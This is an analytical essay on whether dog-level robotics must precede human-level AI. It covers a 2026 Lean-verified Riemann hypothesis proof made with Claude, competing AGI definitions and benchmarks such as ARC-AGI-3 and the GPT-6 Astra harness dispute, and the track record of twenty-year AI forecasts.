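The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of the paradox. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s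 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Software of this kind can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the reviewers found it matched the definition already in the library. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked all 175,187 parts of the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but its rules require publication and a two-year wait.

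It is harder to tell how much of the achievement was Claude's. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of its techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, and he says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, while Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out. Claude's share was at least expert-level mathematics, though the result can't show what Claude would have done without a mathematician.

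LeCun accepts that language models are very good at mathematics, but says they solve only well-defined problems. Proving a theorem in Lean is extremely well defined because the software checks each step, whereas no such software can check whether a living room is tidy.

### Order, dependence and definition

If "dog-level must come before human-level" is a claim about the order in which abilities arrive, it is false, because AI systems could do expert mathematics before a robot could get around an ordinary house. One exception is enough to disprove a "must". A defender can still say that no machine has yet reached human level across the board, so the order of the two complete milestones remains open. But that defender can no longer use evolution to predict which ability comes next.

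The claim may instead be that human-level reasoning depends on animal-level skills. The proof refutes the strongest version, that a machine can't reason expertly about anything until it can perceive and move like an animal. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that reasoning about physical things depends on such skills. A system could excel at number theory and still be bad at judging whether a sofa will fit around a bend in the stairs.

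LeCun's point about well-defined problems suggests another version of the claim that might hold, that only problems without an automatic checker require an animal's understanding of the world. This version can be tested without a robot. If language models became as good as experienced judges at deciding messy property disputes while robots got no better at housework, it would be hard to maintain that good robots have to come before good judgement. LeCun's view would look stronger if the models stayed excellent at proofs but unreliable at disputes for years.

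Finally, someone may define "human-level" to include physical work. Because this is a choice of definition, no machine's performance could refute it. A human-level machine would then have to be able to clear a table and carry the plates through a crowded kitchen, which takes most of the physical skills that robots now lack. Human-level AI couldn't arrive before robots had those skills, but both could arrive in the same month, so the definition doesn't support the ten-year gap in Rohrer's forecast. Even a machine that met this definition might not match a dog's full range of abilities, since people can't follow a scent as dogs do.

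If "human-level AI" covers only work done at a computer, it could arrive years before a dog-level robot. The lack of a dog-level robot by 2021 is then only weak evidence against human-level AI by 2031.

### What a machine can borrow from human text

A language model can start from what people learned through physical experience and wrote down. For example, it can draw on text by people who have wiped up spills, though it has never done so itself. This is the obvious reply to anyone who thinks that reasoning needs a body.

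The reply works well for knowledge that people put into words, such as what a sponge is for, but badly for movement. RT-2 showed this, as did a Physical Intelligence model that had no earlier robot training and failed.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, describes a similar problem in his essay *Sporks of AGI*. He calls simulations, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers surrogate data, because developers use them in place of a robot's own experience. A surrogate helps only with behaviour that works both in the surrogate and on the real robot. More capable models are better at distinguishing the two, so less of what they learn from one carries over to the other. Developers can try to hide the differences, but then the model can't learn to behave differently where it needs to. Levine therefore wants surrogates to supplement real robot data, not replace it.

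Text about housework is, in this sense, a very distant surrogate for doing it. A written proof is actual mathematics, so a model that trains on proofs is practising the job it will later do. Levine's argument therefore helps explain why mathematics came first, without appealing to evolution. It offers little support for the idea that borrowed experience can replace a robot's own.

Some of Levine's readers thought his argument was obvious, and one called it a tautology. That reader said the important question is how much real-world experience a robot needs, since a tennis player can learn mostly from drills and then move on to strong opponents. Physical Intelligence's results on Holson's challenges don't settle this, because its successful model had already learned from many other robots' data. The results also come from Levine's own company.

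Another reader objected that a robot with human-like hands may have more in common with a person than with a robot that has a simple gripper. If so, videos of people would be a closer match for that robot than most existing robot data. The objection has some merit, though Brooks would point out that the videos still don't record touch.

Levine doesn't expect robots to lag for long. In September 2025, his median estimate for when robots could run a household by themselves was 2030, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). He also told the podcast that a robot is "essentially encompassing all AI technology". A household robot needs vision, language and planning as well as movement, which is another reason to expect it to arrive late.

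### Could AI researchers build the dog?

If AI becomes good at research before robots reach the level of a dog, it might help to build those robots. This would reverse the order in Rohrer's forecast, since AI close to the level of a human scientist would come first.

There is little direct evidence for this so far. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, NVIDIA software that takes physical robots through the kind of automatic experiment cycle that AI agents already run on computers, and calls it a crude self-improvement loop. Project Fetch showed that Claude could program a robot dog many times faster than a team of people, but the robot still couldn't bring back the ball. Both are early signs that AI can take over some of the work in robotics, but neither shows that it has sped up robotics as a whole.

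Physical trials are the main obstacle. Suppose an AI researcher wants to know whether a change to a robot's program has raised its success rate from 90% to 92%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the researcher would need about 3,200 attempts with each version. At ten minutes an attempt, one robot running nonstop would take about 44 days. A hundred robots could finish in 11 hours, but they would need a hundred rooms and a person or machine to put everything back after each attempt. Larger improvements take far fewer attempts to detect, so the delay is most serious once a robot is already fairly good.

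Robots also break things while they learn. Levine told Imbue that a robot learning by trial and error in someone's home would probably wave its arm around and break the window, then the dishes, then itself. Babies are clumsy at first too, but they have soft bodies and weak muscles, and their parents are watching. Robots do have one advantage, since developers can copy what one robot has learned to all the others.

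Simulation avoids the breakages and runs much faster, and an AI doing the research could probably write better simulators than we have now. But a simulator only approximates the real world, so someone still has to check the results on a real floor with real plates, and this limits how much faster research can go. If physical trials take up half the time of a robotics project, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only twice as fast. To speed it up further, the AI would have to need fewer trials, for instance by working out from the first few dropped plates what was wrong with the grip.

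## How human-level AI could be recognised

An AI that could do a roboticist's research but couldn't fetch a ball would be human-level by some definitions and not by others. This difference in definitions led to a public dispute in September 2026 over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a test that Brockman cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

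They mostly agreed about what Astra had done but disagreed about what a machine has to do to count as human-level AI. Researchers have been proposing answers to that question since 1950.

### Passing for a person

The oldest criterion is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. People often treat this forecast as a pass mark and say a machine passes if it fools judges three times in ten.

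*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) discusses stricter pass marks. If judges take the machine for a person half the time, they presumably can't tell the two apart. A more cautious rule would require the machine to do better than chance, or better than real people. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did surprisingly well in the same study, partly because judges can only look for the faults they expect, and some thought it was too bad to be a modern AI.

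The conditions of a Turing test matter as much as the score. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) closely followed Turing's three-player set-up with no limit on conversation length, and GPT-4-Turbo failed. In the same year, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations, when the model was told to play a particular kind of person. A perfect imitation would score 50%. The judges chose the machine more often than the human, which suggests they were relying on the wrong clues.

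One question on the forecasting website Metaculus instead requires at least half the judges to rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. If there are five participants, the machine needs to beat only one. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for updating the test rather than abandoning it, and compares the same models in a simple and an enhanced version of the test. A longer test with better judges would be harder, but it would still measure conversation.

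### Doing people's jobs

In 2005 the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, machines must do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. The definition that Open Philanthropy borrowed from Müller and Bostrom sets a threshold on a similar scale, since machines must be able to do most professions. The definition in OpenAI's charter, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is stricter about quality and counts work by its value.

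Whether a machine can do more than half of human work can depend on whether we count occupations, jobs or wages. Suppose a town has 60 cleaners, 30 clerks and 10 translators, and a machine can do everything the clerks and translators do. It can do two of the three occupations, or 67%, but only 40 of the 100 jobs. If a clerk earns twice as much as a cleaner and a translator three times as much, the machine can do 60% of the work measured by wages.

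Counting tasks instead of jobs makes an even larger difference, because a machine that could do 90% of the tasks in every job would still be unable to do any whole job.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. The definition also gives little weight to care and ethical judgement. This is a good objection to the charter, but it applies less to Nilsson's test, which counts a nurse's job as one job whatever it pays.

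Todd's criterion in *Do we already have AGI?* is that an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. Writing before Astra, when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model, he judged that AI had clearly not met this criterion.

### A score for every ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by examining which test results tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system is AGI if it scores 100.

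| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most striking result is that neither model earned a point for long-term memory. A person whose boss corrects the way she writes a date will usually still get it right the following week. Hendrycks's group tests whether a system can do this without a reminder. Systems also lose points for making things up, which the group counts as a failure to retrieve memories accurately.

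The definition describes tasks but does not include a fixed set of questions, so a tester can use the best tests available at the time. That makes it harder for developers to train a model for the exam, but two testers could give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors and motors.

Giving every ability the same weight has drawn criticism. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories. It earns nine points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to keep new information from one session to the next is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself, because it lets strengths in some abilities make up for failures in others.

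One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%. This seems too harsh, because it hides all the progress between them. The ordinary average can mislead only about systems on the way to AGI, because Hendrycks's group requires 100% for AGI and a system that stores no memories can't score more than 90%.

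Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also list ten abilities, but they don't combine the results into a total. Their list differs in including attention, social understanding and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and it also covers controlling a body. They would give the system private tasks that it can't have seen, have outsiders check the results, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The result for each ability is the percentage of these adults that the system beats.

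A system that scores below the median person on even one ability has a significant weakness. If it is above the median on all ten, it matches at least half the sample on each. If it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, it can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell's group would want more evidence before drawing conclusions. These profiles are hypothetical so far, as the group has scored no real system. It says metacognition, attention, learning and social understanding lack good tests.

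An earlier proposal from the same company, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues in 2023, grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. General systems have to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

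Morris's group rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI, the lowest general level. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises that rating as competent narrow AI and no level of AGI, so people can disagree about where a system stands even with a graded scale.

### Two checklists from Metaculus

Forecasters need criteria that somebody can check, and Metaculus has written two lists. A system has to meet all four criteria on a list.

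| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on Winograd questions, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns | Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects |
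| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam from pictures of its pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

A program answering a Winograd question might have to work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The limit on playing time in the Atari game matters because a program could otherwise learn by playing for the equivalent of centuries.

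By February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick thought only the Atari game was left on the first list, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT. But Metaculus requires a single system to do everything on the list, and its moderators want well-informed judges for the Turing test. Metaculus still lists both questions as open.

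The second list is harder in most ways. A machine that can chat for five minutes may contradict itself within two hours, and judges can send it a photograph or a recording to catch it out. The exam questions cover more subjects than almost anyone has studied.

Building the car requires a machine that can use its hands, which the first list does not. According to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, which holds a copy of the question from February 2026, someone may equip the system with suitable arms and hands, but it must then build the car by itself, fitting small parts together in the right order. Brooks expects robots to lack this kind of dexterity for at least another decade.

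However, a robot that built the car once would meet the criterion even if it failed on the next nine attempts. A machine could also satisfy the second list without remembering anything from one day to the next, because that list drops the only item on the first that clearly requires learning.

Critics say both lists are collections of narrow tasks, and that a developer could train a separate system for each task. Metaculus tries to prevent this by requiring a "unified" system rather than several specialised programs joined together. The system must be able, for instance, to explain its answers to exam questions or name the parts of the car as it works. A general planner connected to a general action model, as in Google's robots, would probably count, though the rule leaves room for argument.

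The copy of the second question in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* also requires a score of at least 75% in every subject of the exam, but the copy from February 2026 doesn't. There is good reason to omit that rule, because some of the exam's questions contain errors. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. If the answer key were wrong for 30% of the questions in a subject, a machine that knew the subject perfectly would score 70% and fail.

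### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A machine's existing knowledge matters little by this standard. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test, puts the machine in simple turn-based games without instructions. It has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public. It scores machines on each level against the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A machine that solves a level after wasting many actions therefore gets less credit than one that works out the rules quickly. According to The Decoder, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

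Progress after that was fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. Astra later received two scores 37 points apart.

### One model, two memories

The difference came from the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which determine how much the model thinks before it acts.

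| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A language model has no memory of earlier requests unless the harness supplies it. Suppose Astra works out, after long private reasoning, that a lever opens the door only when the blue block is on the left. With the standard harness, Astra may have to rediscover this unless it writes it in its notes. The Provider Adapter instead preserves the reasoning itself and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

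OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

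So the standard harness measures both how well a model can work out a game and how well it writes notes to use once its earlier reasoning is erased. With the adapter, the score depends much less on the notes. This is closer to the position of the human players, who could remember their reasoning between moves. It also matches how people would use Astra, since any developer can switch on the same features.

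ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing, convincingly, that every model gets the same minimal conditions, so differences in score come from the models. Its second reason, that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way, is more doubtful. A person with severe amnesia might also fail, and we would learn little about their reasoning from the failure. But a functioning memory is part of what most people mean by general intelligence, so it is fair to ask how much of it the model provides.

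Astra's two scores measure different things. Many reports compared its 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a few weeks.

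With a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 also went from 30.2% to clearing every level. If Astra's 99.9% makes it AGI, then Opus 5 with that harness is AGI too, though few people seem to have said so.

In a third arrangement, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the human players had no computer to program. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since developers often don't disclose its parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator, and they propose giving people the same tools.

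The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five other results had changed after publication. Astra's rate of made-up answers on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points. The ARC-AGI-3 figures don't depend on this explanation, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and the adapter's worst result was 96.7%.

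ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said the test measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. He was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

### Astra against the other criteria

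| Criterion | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Five-minute Turing test | Would probably pass, as GPT-4.5 did |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | No accepted result |
| Nilsson's share of jobs | Unmeasured, and manual jobs need a capable robot |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Unpublished, but almost certainly below 100 |
| Burnell and colleagues' profile | Can't be scored until the tests exist |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | At least "emerging"; "competent" across most tasks is unproven |
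| ARC-AGI-3 | Near-perfect with the adapter, 62.7% with the standard harness |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Question still open |
| Metaculus, general | Question still open |

In August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. But a system needs full marks in all ten abilities, so one clear weakness fails it. On a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, much better than its predecessor's 92%. Even so, a well-educated adult who made things up so readily would not get full marks for accurate recall.

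Long-term memory is another likely weakness. The adapter helps Astra remember what it learned earlier in a game, but getting better at a job over several months is a different ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested learning over a longer period by having models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* 10 or 30 times. It encouraged them to take notes and told them to aim for the highest score in the last fifth of their games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed very little sign of improving and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Astra could be tested the same way, but these results don't show how it would do, because all three models are older.

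The evidence about jobs is mixed. Artificial Analysis found that Astra beat its predecessor by about 80 Elo points on long office-type tasks, which means winning about 61% of direct comparisons. But Astra scored about 80 points lower than its predecessor on a test that weights tasks by their economic importance, and it got worse at banking support. These tests don't measure how many whole jobs it could take over.

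Astra has done some household chores with a simulated robot, but that is far short of fitting the wheels on a physical model Ferrari.

### Which people set the standard?

IEEE Spectrum points out that people who accept the definition "AI that can match humans at most tasks" can still disagree about which humans it should match. The choice affects whether AI counts as matching humans on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person solved each game. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored higher, with 62.7% on the standard harness, but on a different set of games, and the 48% estimate is OpenAI's own.

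The foundation's baseline is also higher than it looks, because it uses the median player among those who finished a level and leaves out those who gave up. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, so on those levels it beat a typical successful player. A full run at the setting that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Even if that run covered all 135 games, it cost about $139 a game, compared with the roughly $13 ARC Prize paid people for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

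Requiring a machine to be at least average at everything sets a standard that most people would fail. If the ten abilities in Burnell's list were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them (0.5¹⁰). The true share is larger because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Metaculus checked that at least some people can meet each of its four criteria for general AI, but that doesn't show that anyone can meet all of them.

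An average person is a reasonable standard for intelligence, since nobody denies that average people are intelligent. The standard is too low for employment, because the average person can't fill a tooth or design a bridge, and a machine that replaced dentists would have to be as good as a dentist. But the average person could perhaps have learned dentistry, so a test of learning may be a fairer way to compare a machine with people in general than a test of existing knowledge.

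### Fixed criteria and moving ones

The best argument for fixing a criterion in advance is that people who choose one after seeing the result can always get the answer they want. Someone who thinks machines will never match people can keep finding new things that machines can't do. A company with shares to sell can choose a standard that its product already meets, and Walsh suggests that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also saying that it is close.

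Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* announces that AGI is here because Astra meets a definition the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. Forrester takes pride in not having changed that definition, but the standard was low from the start. Its first stage of AGI requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is much weaker than Morris's "competent" level, despite the similar name.

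People who revise their criteria for human-level AI can cite chess as a precedent. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term AGI became popular among researchers frustrated by projects such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Since a machine had won without general intelligence, it would have been silly to keep chess as the criterion for it.

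A test also loses what Rohrer called range once every good system gets nearly full marks. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra brought ARC-AGI-3 close to that point about six months after the test came out. The day after its Astra results, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its general index, with harder tasks and more private questions to make it harder to game. After such changes, nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones unless someone reruns the older models.

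OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* sets out Stuart Shieber's principles for awarding prizes of this sort. The criteria should be absolute, so that being the best entrant isn't enough to win, but the judges should apply the spirit of the rules rather than the letter. For example, a machine that passed a Turing test by pretending to be a bored teenager would meet only the letter of the rules.

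Much of the disagreement goes away if the definition stays fixed while the tests change. ARC Prize has done roughly this, replacing its test twice while keeping the aim of measuring how far AI is from learning as people do. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a machine was AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with its earlier position.

Correcting an error in a criterion while a forecast is running, such as removing a wrong answer from an exam, does little harm because it makes the criterion work as intended. Adding a requirement, however, changes what the forecasters agreed to predict. If Metaculus now thinks a general AI should also be able to learn a job over several months, it can write a third question and leave the existing one, with its model Ferrari task, unchanged.

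## How uncertain a twenty-year forecast is

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He gave a date and a demanding definition that included manual work, so it was clear by 1985 that he had been wrong. Rohrer also made a twenty-year forecast in about 2011, but he said only that human-level AI "may" arrive by then.

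By 1973, few researchers in the field still shared Simon's confidence. That year the AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey of British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. According to a summary quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, almost none of the scientists expected human-level computing within twenty years, and their answers divided roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. An answer of 50 years meant 2023, which was also too early by most definitions.

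Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and thinks people now exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier failures had made them cautious. So experts have not been constantly promising human-level AI and missing the date.

### Is it always twenty years away?

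People often complain that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked this against a database of 257 AI predictions, the earliest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year that a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. A survey of dozens of scientists therefore counted the same as one journalist's remark. The method also discards a lot of information. Rohrer's "may" about 2031 and his "bet" on 2061 would have to become one year, and it isn't obvious which.

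Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work sound important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong at that stage of the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala rejected another idea, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

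Twenty-year predictions made in 1965, 1985 and 2005 would point to 1985, 2005 and 2025, and at most one of those dates can be right. This is a good reason to give less weight to the next person who says "twenty years", though it doesn't make any particular forecast wrong. A forecast's resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence against it. A prediction made in 1960 could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was shorter than 52 years, so the failed predictions were bound to have mostly short horizons.

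Another reason Armstrong and Sotala expected poor results is that research on expertise suggests experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained and tries again. A researcher who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have retired before the answer is known, and has time for only two or three such predictions in a career.

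Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that takes only work and money from progress that needs a new idea. Project managers are fairly good at estimating how long the first kind will take. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, and they suggested that the problem's age was a sign that it wouldn't be solved soon. Alpöge released his and Claude's proof 14 years later.

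### The mislabelled column

The paper's conclusion that experts' predictions look like everyone else's rests on a mistake. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, points out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. AI Impacts thinks Armstrong and Sotala misread a column for how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to mean that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. It appeared 62 times, exactly the number of experts in the paper.

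As a result, Brooks, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending on whether they had given reasons that day. Goertzel counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept that they made an error, and Armstrong divided the predictions again by the forecasters' actual backgrounds:

| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
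| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. AGI researchers chose 10 to 25 years twice as often as other AI researchers. They may have known more, but people who think general AI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it. Rohrer, who presented BECCA at an AGI conference, fits the pattern. Armstrong still saw a general preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", and this is all that remains of the original finding.

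AI Impacts later corrected the database and cut it from 95 predictions to 65, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The average date moved from 2040 to 2046, but the median stayed at 2030. Rohrer's twenty-year forecast, which ends in about 2031, was therefore close to the median of other published predictions.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who read and talk to each other can settle on the same date without many independent reasons for it. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a similar collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Rohrer was one of Kruel's respondents.

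Muehlhauser suspects that when people have no idea how long a technology will take, they tend to say 10 to 50 years. A shorter estimate seems unreasonable if nobody knows how to build the technology, and a longer one seems overconfident unless there is a specific obstacle. Both of Rohrer's horizons for human-level AI fall in that range. Muehlhauser's own 70% confidence interval in 2016 was 10 to 120 years, and he called it unstable.

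### Rohrer's words as probabilities

To see how much Rohrer's forecast committed him to, it helps to put numbers on it. He never gave the numbers below, so they are only an illustration. The calculation assumes that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year:

chance of arrival within n years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

Suppose that when Rohrer said he would "bet" on human-level AI within fifty years, he meant that it had a 50% chance. The chance of getting through fifty years without it is then also 50%. Twenty years is two-fifths of that time, so the chance of getting through twenty years without it is 0.5^0.4, or 76%. That leaves a 24% chance that it arrives. A more confident bet gives higher figures:

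| What "bet" on fifty years meant | Yearly chance | Within twenty years | In the last five, after fifteen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 24% | 7% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 47% | 15% |

About fifteen of Rohrer's twenty years have passed. The last column gives the chance that human-level AI will arrive by about 2031 if it has not arrived already. The figures fall from 24% to 7% and from 47% to 15% only because about five years remain instead of twenty.

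Rohrer gave one explicit probability when he told Kruel that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2032. If the yearly chance is constant, 10% over twenty years becomes only 23% over fifty, and few people would bet on that at even odds. To reach 50% after fifty years, the yearly chance has to rise from about 0.5% in the first twenty years to an average of about 1.9% in the next thirty. So if Rohrer meant both answers, he must have expected progress to raise the yearly chance of human-level AI over time.

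The main weakness of the constant-chance calculation is that it ignores progress in AI. It treats waiting for human-level AI like waiting to throw a six, where fifteen failures make no difference to the next throw. Someone who in 2011 gave it a 50% chance of arriving within fifty years would, in 2026, still give it a 50% chance of arriving within the next fifty. The answer would be the same whether AI had since learned to prove theorems or all research had stopped in 2012.

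Research continues, and AI now does much of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. These figures come from the companies, and a large amount of AI-written code can produce a much smaller gain in the speed of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years, but notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

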